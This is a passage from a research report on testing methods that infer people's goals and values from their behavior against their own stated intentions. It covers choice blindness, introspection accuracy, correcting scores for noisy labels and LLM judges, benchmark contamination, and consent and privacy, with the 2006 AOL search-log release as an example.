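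The same is true of the detergent study. If 10% of students name Tide without a cue and 20% do so with one, about half of the cued students who named it would have done so anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may be an accurate explanation. The experiment shows that some students' explanations left out a cause, but it doesn't identify which students those were.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

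In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual errors. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

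Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they claimed afterward to have noticed. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that could only fit their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so the explanations sometimes still reflected the real choice.

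This failure is called *choice blindness*. Hall (2010) found it for tastes and smells as well, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped. The study used a task that companies use to train AI systems, in which people compare two answers and pick the better one. Each of 50 online workers made 20 comparisons, and on four of them the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. The workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, this worker praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it said that Lucifer *is* a planet.

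These results are a serious problem for labels people give while looking at a record of their own behavior. If a log wrongly shows that Maya clicked on a red kettle, she may explain why she likes red. Participants in EPIC-KITCHENS watched real video of themselves, which avoids false records, but the results suggest that what people see on screen can shape their explanations. Researchers could measure this by adding a few false entries to a log, counting how many people explain them as their own actions, and debriefing everyone properly afterward.

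It would go too far to conclude that people don't know what they want. Participants had little at stake when choosing between faces, and Wu's workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the choices were therefore probably close to arbitrary. Johansson and colleagues remark that someone who reaches for a bottle of beer very rarely ends up holding a glass of milk.

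A mistaken report can also become true later. Wu cites experiments in which swapping the faces people had chosen influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. An explanation that is a poor label for the choice a person has already made may therefore be a good label for their next one.

### People who know their own weights

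Until recently, few researchers had properly tested how well people can report the weight they give to different features when choosing. Those weights are close to what a value inference method tries to estimate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two movies. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them and in which direction.

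The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices alone. For each person, they considered both a weighted sum of all nine features and shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature or counting every relevant feature equally. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the weighted sum, but it best described only about 40% of participants.

To test whether people were just guessing from their own choices, the researchers paid other participants to work out the weights from those same choices. The table gives the average correlation with the estimated weights.

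| Who reported the weights | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who chose | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| A paid observer | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

People's reports were more accurate than the guesses of observers who had seen all their choices and had a financial incentive to be accurate. If people's reports came only from shared theories about what matters in a home, as Nisbett and Wilson's account suggests, the two groups should have been equally accurate. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

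Some people had an easy task because they had used only one feature and just had to name it. Without them, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, so these easy cases don't explain the result. People were less accurate about how they had decided. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues used weights inferred from behavior to check people's statements. A test of value inference does the reverse, using statements to check what a method inferred from behavior. Either source could be wrong, but if both were mostly wrong, and for unrelated reasons, they would be unlikely to agree this well, so the match supports both.

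It also helps with the perverse shopper. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation fits the choices just as well, but it reverses the sign of every weight, so the correlation of 0.80 would become −0.80. To keep that explanation, we would have to believe that people choose the opposite of what they want and consistently misreport what they want.

The conditions favored accurate reports, because participants saw the features laid out in a table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. A shopper may be less aware of being influenced by a photograph or the order of items on a page. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures of personality, reasoning or self-reflection reliably predicted who would do well. Researchers therefore can't identify people who report accurately by asking them how well they know themselves,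 but they could start with a short version of this task and see whose reports match their choices.

The data, code and materials are public, in a repository that Morris and colleagues opened in 2023. The data include 723 people who each made 100 choices and reported how much weight they gave each feature, so this is one of the larger collections for testing a method's estimates of an individual's weights.

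### Knowing what you are doing without watching yourself

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a different reason to trust people about their goals. She argued that we know some things about ourselves without observation. Maya knows she is buying a kettle without watching her hand move the mouse, because that is what she set out to do, whereas an observer has to infer it from the evidence.

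This would explain why the stocking buyers were right about their task and wrong about the effect of position. Knowing what you are trying to do is part of doing it on purpose. But the buyers needed evidence about causes to know what made one pair look better, and they had no special advantage in judging that.

Anscombe did not think that people's words, or even their private thoughts, settle what they intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes her argument against the idea that we can choose our intentions by telling ourselves a suitable story. Her example was a bomber who kills civilians to force a surrender while telling himself that their deaths are accidental. He intends the deaths, whatever he tells himself, because they are his means of forcing the surrender.

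A sincere statement about a goal can still be false, because the bomber may believe his own account. His intent depends on the role that the deaths play in his plan, and his behavior can be evidence of that role. If he changes his route whenever the civilians move, he is aiming at them. For such cases, a dataset should keep enough of the behavior for researchers to challenge the intent label.

### What payment for honest answers can fix

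People have little reason to lie about most goals in these datasets, such as looking for a kettle. Honesty is a less safe assumption when the truth is embarrassing, when disagreement feels rude, or when the answer might influence a decision.

Politeness could account for some choice blindness. Nine of Wu's workers didn't object to any swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. They may have noticed and said nothing, or they may have realized only when the questionnaire prompted them. Wu also cites pupil measurements suggesting that some participants detect a swap without reporting it. But Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews after the photograph experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation. Wu argues that the cause doesn't matter to companies that collect such labels, because the wrong label goes into the data either way. It does matter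 to anyone designing a new dataset, because a button marked "that isn't what I chose" would help only participants who stayed silent out of politeness.

People often stay silent about things that embarrass them, which may be why sexual queries were much rarer in Broder's survey than in the search log. People can also deny a motive they find unflattering. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but persistently denied that the others had influenced them. The participants may have been unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it, and their answers look the same either way.

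A strategic answer is one chosen for its effect. A resident who doesn't want a wind turbine near their house could tell the municipality that they care about the landscape, because that sounds better than caring about the price of the house. A method that inferred self-interest from how the resident divided their 100 points would be right, but it would be scored as wrong if the label were the resident's stated reason.

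Economists often deal with dishonest answers by paying for honest ones, as with the $2 card in Cason and Plott's experiment. This depends on attaching a real consequence to the answer, which isn't possible for a stated intention because no one can look up what Maya intended and pay her for reporting it correctly.

Researchers would have to pay for agreement with something they can observe, and each option creates a problem. If they pay Maya when her later behavior fits her statement, she can earn the money by changing her behavior to match. If they pay her for matching what other people say about similar purchases, she has an incentive to give the most common reason instead of her own. If they pay her for agreeing with a model's inference, her statement is no longer an independent test of that model.

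Payment still helps get people to answer carefully. A flat fee per answer compensates them for their time without favoring any particular content. But careful and honest people can still lack a settled preference, and preference reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's special incentives. For embarrassing goals, privacy and the option to decline are likely to help more than money, because people who can't refuse may invent an answer. Researchers should record a refusal as a missing label.

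### One purchase with several true descriptions

If Maya had a definite intention, knows what it was, and honestly labels it "buy a kettle", is the method wrong to infer "save money"?

In Anscombe's most famous example, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills the water tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the water, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. All four descriptions of his one action are true. We can find the ones under which he acts intentionally by repeatedly asking "Why?" He moves his arm to work the pump, and works the pump to fill the tank.

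Maya's purchase also has several true descriptions, and the one she gives depends on the question.

| Question | Maya's answer | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing on this website? | Buying a kettle | The goal of the session |
| Why do you need one? | My sister's broke, and it's her birthday | A further goal that the purchase serves |
| Why did you pick this one? | It was the cheapest | The rationale for one click |
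| Why does the price matter to you? | I hate wasting money | A value, if it also guides her other choices |

"Buy a kettle" and "save money" can therefore both be right, because Maya wanted a kettle and chose among the ones on offer by price. A test that compares the method's answer with a single sentence from Maya will count a correct inference as a mistake whenever the two describe different parts of her plan. Before collecting labels, researchers should decide which row of the table the method should fill in, and then ask Maya about that row.

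A true description of an action isn't always a correct answer about the person's intention. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* quotes the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's. He is sawing Smith's plank, but he has no intention concerning Smith's property. Similarly, if the kettle's manufacturer is about to go bankrupt, Maya's purchase may help keep it in business, but a method that infers she wanted to rescue the company is wrong.

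Side effects that people know about are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man whose job is to pump water to a household and who keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned. It says he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm and only wants to do his job. He should answer yes to a form that asks "Did you do this intentionally?" but no to one that asks "Is this what you were trying to achieve?" Two datasets could therefore give the same act opposite labels because they worded the question differently.

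In the shopping example, Maya may know that the cheapest kettle will probably break within a year and end up in a landfill. She isn't trying to create waste, so a method that infers that goal is wrong. A method that infers she cares more about price than about waste may well be right, but her statement "I'm buying a kettle" can't confirm it, so someone would have to ask her about waste.

One solution is to show people several descriptions and have them accept or reject each one, so that Maya can say yes to both "buying a kettle" and "saving money". But people may accept any description that sounds plausible. In the detergent study, about a third of students agreed, when asked directly, that the word pairs had probably influenced them. For one product, far more students reported an influence than the cues could have affected. Researchers should therefore include some plausible descriptions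 that they know to be false, for example by assigning participants a goal for part of the study. The share of these false descriptions that people accept helps show how far to trust their other answers.

### Intentions that never became actions

Maya may say on Monday that she will buy a kettle this week and still not have one on Sunday. Her statement didn't predict what happened, but it could still have been a true report of what she intended on Monday.

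The gap between intention and action is large. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, for example to exercise or use sunscreen. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behavior changed by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person ranked above about 75% of untreated people in intention but only about 64% in behavior. In a later review, Sheeran and Webb estimated that people carry out roughly half of their intentions. If researchers discarded every unfulfilled intention as a false label, they would lose about half of their labels, including many true ones.

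Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on *Intention*, explains why with an example of Anscombe's. A man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong and the detective should correct it, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the list is fine and the shopper should change what is in the basket.

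A stated intention is like the shopper's list, while a label that an observer writes from a recording is like the detective's. When a stated intention and the behavior disagree, the error may be in the behavior. Maya's website may have crashed, or she may have ordered a coffee grinder by mistake. Someone who takes a wrong turn while trying to walk home by the shortest route still intended to take that route, and a good method should recognize that intention, just as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program recognized a goal behind a failed plan.

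Maya may also have changed her mind. In that case, her statement was true on Monday but out of date by Wednesday, like the old plans that students left in Crystal Island. A later question can help distinguish a change of mind from an obstacle or a mistake, provided that researchers keep the original statement alongside the later answer. Asking people about their intentions also has a small effect on what they do, so a statement can alter the behavior it describes.

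Some real intentions leave no trace. If Maya meant to buy a kettle but never opened a browser, no method can infer that from her browsing history. Researchers should exclude such cases from scoring or report them separately, because the misses are due to missing evidence in the record rather than a fault in the method.

### When a statement can be the standard

A person's stated intent is a sound standard when it describes a concrete goal they are pursuing or about to pursue, they report it at the time, and they have no reason to hide it. "I'm looking for a kettle for my sister" meets these conditions if Maya types it as she opens the website. All four premises are then fairly safe, as long as the method is supposed to find the goal of the session. The intentions people typed in *Act2Intention* come close to meeting the conditions, although the original wording would make better labels than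 the edited versions. If a method contradicts a statement that meets the conditions, the method should be marked wrong.

Reports of how much different features mattered are the next most reliable. Morris and colleagues' results justify using them when people have just made many similar choices with the features in plain view. A shopper's explanation for a single click is less reliable, because the page layout may have influenced the click without the shopper noticing. It still records what the shopper took to be the reason, which is useful for testing whether a method can predict people's explanations.

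A person's statement is only one piece of evidence about their lasting values, sensitive motives and anything they reconstruct long afterward. Maya may call herself thrifty because she is, because she would like to be, or because she was asked just after buying the cheapest kettle. Her purchases over the following year could reasonably change which explanation we believe. Her statement should still count, and how much depends on how often people like her are wrong about such things.

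## Scoring an inference method when the labels may be wrong

Suppose shoppers state their goals correctly 80% of the time, and a method infers the true goal in 90% of sessions. If we score the method against the shoppers' statements, it will look less accurate than it is. We can correct for this if we know how often the statements are wrong, but only if the method's mistakes are unrelated to the shoppers' mistakes.

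### How wrong labels lower a score

Let K be the number of possible goals, q the probability that a label is right, and a the probability that the method is right about the true goal. The method's answer matches the label if both are right, which happens with probability aq when their errors are independent. It also matches if both are wrong and name the same wrong goal. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − q). If the errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong goals, the two will agree in one out of every K − 1 of these cases. The measured accuracy m is therefore

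m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)/(K − 1)

With five goals, q = 0.8 and a = 0.9, this gives 0.72 + 0.005 = 0.725, so a method that is right 90% of the time scores 72.5%. A perfect method scores only 80%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that no method has a higher expected score than a perfect one if label errors depend only on the true goal and, for each goal, the right label is more common than any particular wrong one.

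Wrong labels also make methods harder to tell apart. In this example, a ten-point difference in true accuracy changes the score by only 7.5 points.

To recover the true accuracy, we solve the formula for a:

a = (m − r)/(q − r), where r = (1 − q)/(K − 1)

Here r is 0.05, and (0.725 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) gives back 0.9. This estimate depends heavily on q. If we had believed that 85% of the labels were right, we would have estimated the method's accuracy at about 85%; with 75%, the estimate would have been about 96%.

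Estimating q requires some sessions with a better source for the goal. Researchers could assign goals to some participants and later ask them what they had been trying to do. But repeating an instruction is probably easier than describing one's own goal, so this estimate of q would tend to be too high, which would make the method look worse than it is.

People's errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A gift buyer is more likely to say "I'm saving money" than "I resell kettles". Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved that the method with the highest score is guaranteed to be the best if and only if errors are spread evenly. In one of their tests, 42% of the labels were wrong in an uneven way, and the decision tree with the highest score was 18% less accurate than the best one. But in 93% of the settings they tried, using wrong labels to decide when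 to stop training neural networks worked about as well as using correct labels. Researchers therefore can't rely on rankings when errors are uneven, though the rankings may still be correct.

### When a method makes the same mistakes as people

The correction fails badly if a method has learned to predict what people say, including their mistakes. The table applies the formula to three methods, again with five goals and statements that are right 80% of the time.

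| Method | Right about the goal | Score against statements | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the true goal | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Always predicts what the person says | 80% | 100% | 127% |
| Predicts every wrong statement and three quarters of the right ones | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The method that always predicts people's statements gets a perfect score and beats the one that always finds the true goal. The impossible estimate of 127% would at least alert us to a problem. We would get no such warning about the method in the last row, which is wrong about the goal in 40% of sessions but gets the same score as the method that always finds it.

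Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the older test detects only half of all cases. A new test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% if the two tests tend to miss the same patients.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. On the mislabeled examples, larger image classifiers agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often, because they had learned the labelers' systematic errors. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models on the two benchmarks studied in detail. But on one of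 them, a small model would have overtaken a larger one if the share of mislabeled examples had been six percentage points higher.

Labels and inferences about people's reasons may be especially prone to the same errors. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study of the novel apparently shared a mistaken belief about what had moved them, and a language model that has learned that belief could repeat their error.

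One way to tell whether a method finds people's true goals or only predicts their statements is to test it on assigned goals too. A method that finds true goals should score higher against the assigned goals than against the statements, and a method that predicts statements should do the reverse.

### Treating a statement as evidence

Instead of treating a statement as simply right or wrong, we can combine it with the person's behavior using Bayes' rule:

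P(goal | actions, statement) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(statement | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a shopper wants either to save money or to get a gift quickly, and that the two goals are equally common. The shopper says "I'm trying to save money" but pays extra for express delivery. Suppose also that 10% of savers and 60% of gift buyers pay for express delivery, and that 90% of savers and 20% of gift buyers would say they were trying to save money. Some gift buyers might say so because the recipient is in the room.

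| Goal | P(goal) | P(express delivery) | P(statement) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save money | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 43% |
| Get a gift quickly | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 57% |

The statement alone would put the probability that the buyer wanted to save money at 82%, and the delivery choice alone would put it at 14%. Together, they leave us unsure whether saving money was the goal. If only 5% of gift buyers would claim to be saving money, the two together would put the probability at 75%. We therefore need to know how often people with other goals would say the same thing.

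The formula assumes that the actions and the statement are independent once we know the goal. This fails if people look at what they did and make up a reason that fits. Someone who sees a cheap kettle in their cart may say "saving money" whatever their goal was. The statement then repeats what the cart already showed, so multiplying the two probabilities counts the same evidence twice. To avoid this, we should replace P(statement | goal) with P(statement | goal, actions), which is harder to estimate.

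The combined probability is a poor answer key for a method that infers goals from the same actions, even though it may be the best available guess about the shopper's goal. If the answer key and the method both rely on the assumption that savers avoid express delivery, they will agree even if that assumption is wrong. It is safer to leave the actions out of the answer key and use the 82% from the statement, so that an answer of "save money" earns 0.82 points and "get a gift quickly" earns 0.18.

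### A written objective is also evidence

Even someone who carefully writes down an objective may leave out things they care about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never considers lava, so the reward function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that follows the function literally will drive through any lava on its route.

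Inverse reward design means inferring what the author of a reward function really wants from the function they wrote and the environment they had in mind. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

This applies the same Boltzmann model to what a person writes instead of what they do. V measures how good the resulting behavior would be in that environment under the true reward, and a higher β means a more skilled author.

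Alice's environment contained no lava, so V is the same whether or not she minds the robot driving through it. What she wrote is therefore not evidence of whether she minds. In simulations, a robot that remained uncertain about this and planned cautiously avoided the lava.

People leave things out of ordinary instructions as well. Suppose Maya looks at a page of kettles and tells a shopping assistant to buy the cheapest. The assistant then finds a cheaper one on another site, but the manufacturer has recalled it because it can catch fire. The cheapest kettle on Maya's page was also the cheapest safe one, so her instruction fits either goal. If a dataset records her goal as "buy the cheapest kettle", a method that infers "buy the cheapest safe kettle" will lose points even though its answer is closer to what she wants.

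*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments. It treats these functions as independent evidence about the true reward, as the earlier formula does with actions and statements. This helps if a designer forgets different things each time, but not if the designer never thinks about safety and so omits it from every function.

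### When two answers count as the same

Different reward functions can describe the same wants. Measuring a participant's pay in cents instead of dollars multiplies every reward by 100, and a $5 fee for showing up adds the same amount to every outcome. Neither changes which choice is best. In a game with many moves, a bonus for entering a room and an equal penalty for leaving it cancel out if the player always ends up outside. A test that compared the numbers directly would count all these differences as errors.

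In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance measure called EPIC that avoids this. It first removes bonuses that cancel out in this way. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen set of situations and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Suppose the true rewards for buying a cheap, a medium and an expensive kettle are 3, 2 and 1, and a method infers 60, 40 and 20. The correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, so the inferred rewards count as correct. If the method wrongly models the shopper as perverse and infers −3, −2 and −1, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

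The result depends on which situations researchers include. If none of them contains lava, the distance between a reward function that ignores lava and one that penalizes it can be zero. Researchers can also give the inferred reward function to a planner, let it act in new environments and measure how much true reward it earns, as Schwarzer and colleagues did with their robot arm. The planner must be competent, because a perverse planner would turn the perverse shopper's reward function back into sensible behavior. Both tests require a known true reward, so they suit payment schedules and game scores better than statements in people's own words.

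Counting shared words is a poor way to compare an inferred intention with a label when both are written in words. "Buy the cheapest kettle" and "buy the priciest kettle" share three of their four words but describe opposite aims. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that such measures correlate poorly with human judgments of whether two intents match. They compared individual facts, and also used a model to estimate whether each sentence implies the other, then averaged the two results. "Buy the cheapest kettle" implies "buy a kettle", but not the reverse, so an ideal model would give this pair an average of about 0.5.

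The fact-based score comes from a language model and varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Two of the methods Cohen and colleagues tested on Mind2Web scored 0.659 and 0.653, a difference too small to show that one is better.

### When the judge is a language model

A language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but it also makes errors. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains safety classifiers to consider the intent behind a user's prompt, used a model to rate inferred intents as good, decent or bad matches for ones written by human annotators. On 100 comparisons, its ratings agreed with a domain expert's 64% of the time and with another person's 51% of the time. The researchers had balanced the sample, so these figures don't show how often the model would agree with people on ordinary cases. The paper treats the model's ratings as a useful but imperfect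 measure, not as ground truth.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for such errors with a formula from 1978:

true accuracy = (share the judge accepts + s₀ − 1)/(s₀ + s₁ − 1)

Here s₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and s₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Researchers estimate both by having people check some of the answers.

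Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a method is right half the time, the judge will accept 60% of its answers, and the formula recovers the true accuracy: (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. Without the correction, this judge's acceptance rate overstates true accuracies below 75% and understates those above it.

The correction can take a lot of human work. In this example, the uncertainty formula that Lee and colleagues use implies that people would have to check about 640 answers, half right and half wrong, to get a 95% confidence interval ten percentage points wide, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If s₀ + s₁ − 1 is only 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the share of accepted answers changes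 the estimate by ten percentage points.

Researchers can reuse the same human checks for several methods only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for each. A judge that overrates fluent writing would favor methods that produce it.

### Running the test

Before running a method, researchers should remove the label and any text that reveals it, such as task descriptions, file names and plans that a player typed into the game. People's own search queries can stay because they are behavior, but participants with assigned tasks may have copied words from the instructions, so researchers should report results for their queries separately. To check for remaining leaks, researchers can give the method only the file names and task numbers. If it does better than guessing, the names or numbers reveal the goal.

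They should then score the method at several points in each session, because a goal that is obvious at the checkout may be hard to infer earlier, when an assistant could still help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored their program a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through recordings of simulated players. In the puzzle with three gems, its top choice was right 74% of the time at all three points, but the average probability it gave to the true goal rose from 0.37 to 0.51 to 0.61, an improvement that scoring only the top choice would have missed. In a small check with recordings of five people, the top choice was right 79% of the time at the three-quarter point.

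An assistant can't know when a session is three quarters over, so it also makes sense to score after fixed numbers of actions.

Each score should be compared with the score from always guessing the most common goal. For the academics' search queries, always answering "informational" would have matched about 90% of the searchers' labels, so a method that scored 88% would have done worse than that constant guess. If goals differ between websites, the comparison should use the most common goal on each site.

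Human observers can show how much a person could infer from the same recording. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the goal every six steps in ten recordings. Their program's probabilities correlated with people's average guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an older method based on inverse reinforcement learning. The correlation measures how closely the program matches people, not how often either is right, so observers should also be scored against the known goal. If both the method and the observers miss a goal, the recording may not contain enough information to infer it.

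People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any method can match them. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) estimated this limit for 258 psychology experiments by splitting the participants in half and comparing the two halves' answers. In the experiments that used text, one half's answers accounted for 93% of the variation in the other's, while the best of 50 language models accounted for 59%. The models therefore had considerable room to match people more closely, but many of the experiments had no correct answer, so these figures don't measure the models' accuracy.

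All of a person's sessions should go into either the training data or the test data, so that a method can't rely on individual habits, as some models apparently did on *Act2Intention*. Having many sessions from each person also makes results less certain than the number of sessions suggests. If each of n people supplies k answers, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of c, the data are worth about

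nk/(1 + (k − 1)c)

independent answers. The 51 shoppers in OPeRA gave 604 reasons, or about 12 each. With a correlation of 0.1, these would be worth about 290 independent answers, and the margin of error would be about six percentage points instead of four.

### Has the model already seen the answers?

Most of the datasets in this report are public, so a language model may have trained on them, a problem called *contamination*. Mind2Web includes the instruction with each recording, so a model that has memorized both could give the right goal without inferring it.

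MovieLens-1M contains about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, and estimates of how much of it language models have memorized vary widely. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites rates of about 81% for GPT-4 and 13% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) found rates between 0.03% and 0.22% in three other models. Its test was demanding because the model saw all but one of a person's records and had to supply the remaining one. A low rate on this test doesn't show that the data had no influence on the model.

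In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to find weaker signs that models had memorized tables of data. They hid some values in a row and asked models to choose the real ones from five options, then repeated the test on altered copies of the table. In one copy, they redrew each column separately, which kept the common values common but broke the links between values in the same row. They found evidence of contamination in four of eight datasets, including some where models had failed to reproduce a single row from memory.

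This test would need changes before researchers could use it on behavioral data. Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real table. But a model that has learned how shoppers generally behave should also be able to guess a missing click, and should do better on real sessions than on scrambled ones, even if it has never seen the data.

Another approach is to reword the test questions and see whether scores fall. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analyzed 47 older public models on four sets of exam-style questions. The models' rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, so contamination had hardly affected the order. One model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions fell 17 places when the wording changed,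 which shows that the method can detect an unfair advantage. But rewording also made one set of questions harder for all the models, so the comparison needs to include a model that wasn't trained on the test questions.

The results for behavior data are less reassuring. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a mixture that included a tenth of their test data, then built several recommendation systems on that model. They measured how often each system ranked an item a person liked above one the person didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. On Amazon book data, the contaminated model lowered one system's score from 0.82 to 0.75 and raised another's from 0.72 to 0.77, which reversed their order. All the systems used the same model, so equal exposure doesn't guarantee an equal effect. However, six sevenths of the mixture came from unrelated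 datasets, which probably explains some of the drops in score.

The safest check is to test the model on data it can't have seen. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used US household survey data released in October 2024 to test a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023. Testing newer models requires newer data, so researchers who publish a dataset should keep some people's sessions private for later tests. For older datasets, they could repeat the original study with a few dozen new participants. If a model does much better on the published sessions than on the new ones, it may have seen the published data, although people's habits may also have changed since the first study. Running both sets through an older method that can't have memorized anything, such as Blaylock and Allen's counting program, would help separate these explanations.

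## Consent, privacy and who is missing from the data

Keeping some sessions private stops language models from training on the answers. Participants may also want privacy, because a record of what they were trying to do can embarrass or harm them. Their decisions about what to share determine which goals a dataset contains, so consent affects the accuracy of a test as well as its ethics.

### Why a reason is more sensitive than a click

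Suppose a log shows Maya buying the cheapest kettle at two in the morning. Many explanations fit, which makes her values hard to infer but also gives her some privacy. She loses that privacy if the dataset includes her answer to a pop-up asking why she bought it: "My sister left her husband tonight and has nothing." The answer also exposes her sister, who never agreed to take part.

Data that pair behavior with personal facts also let researchers infer those facts about other people. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published a study of about 58,000 volunteers' Facebook "likes", profile details and questionnaire answers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages about explicitly gay topics.

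A volunteer could hardly have foreseen this from their own likes, because what a like reveals depends on what thousands of other people have disclosed. The same is true of intent data. If a few hundred shoppers explain their late-night purchases, someone can train a model on their answers and use it to guess why millions of shoppers who never joined the study buy things late at night.

### Four separate agreements

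A participant in a study of shopping might agree to some uses of the data and refuse others.

| Consent to | What Maya would be accepting |
|---|---|
| Recording | A browser plugin saves her clicks for four weeks |
| Inference about herself | Researchers use the clicks to estimate whether she is thrifty, ill or in debt |
| Public release | Anyone can download her sessions |
| Reuse for training AI | Companies train shopping assistants on her sessions |

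People can consent to one use of their conversations without consenting to others. The 20 people who chatted with the bot Day let a model infer their values, but the researchers deleted the chats instead of releasing them. People who published ChatGPT conversations through the share button made the text public without agreeing to a study of their intentions.

The phone users in *Act2Intention* gave unusually clear consent to having their intentions inferred. The manufacturer that recorded them explained this purpose and warned them about privacy risks. Most people who accept a request to "collect usage data" are told much less.

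A dataset licence such as CC BY sets out what the publisher allows others to do with the files, but the publisher can't use it to consent on behalf of participants who agreed to narrower uses.

The recording software can also share data without the researchers' knowledge. A study at Northeastern University examined nine platforms that employers use to monitor workers. All nine sent identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to other companies in a single session. Researchers who use commercial recording software should check where it sends data before they promise participants that only the research team will see it.

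### What AOL published in 2006

In August 2006, researchers at the internet company AOL publicly posted about 20 million searches, made by some 650,000 customers over three months, for other researchers to use. The files showed what each person typed, when they typed it and which sites they opened from the results. AOL had replaced usernames with numbers, but each person kept the same number throughout, so all their searches could be linked. This made the files useful for studying how people pursue a goal over several weeks, but it also made individuals easier to identify.

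Within days, the New York Times reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Arnold had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the last name Arnold, and homes sold in a local subdivision. Few people would make all of these searches, though each one alone fits many people.

Arnold had also searched for hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine. A reader of the log might have concluded that she was ill and smoked. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, and that one of them needed to quit smoking, like the friend in the TREC task. The release therefore exposed true facts about Arnold and could also lead strangers to false conclusions about her.

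AOL took the files down and apologized, but people had already copied them, and the copies kept circulating. AOL's chief technology officer resigned, and the company dismissed two employees. Customers sued, and AOL settled the case in 2013.

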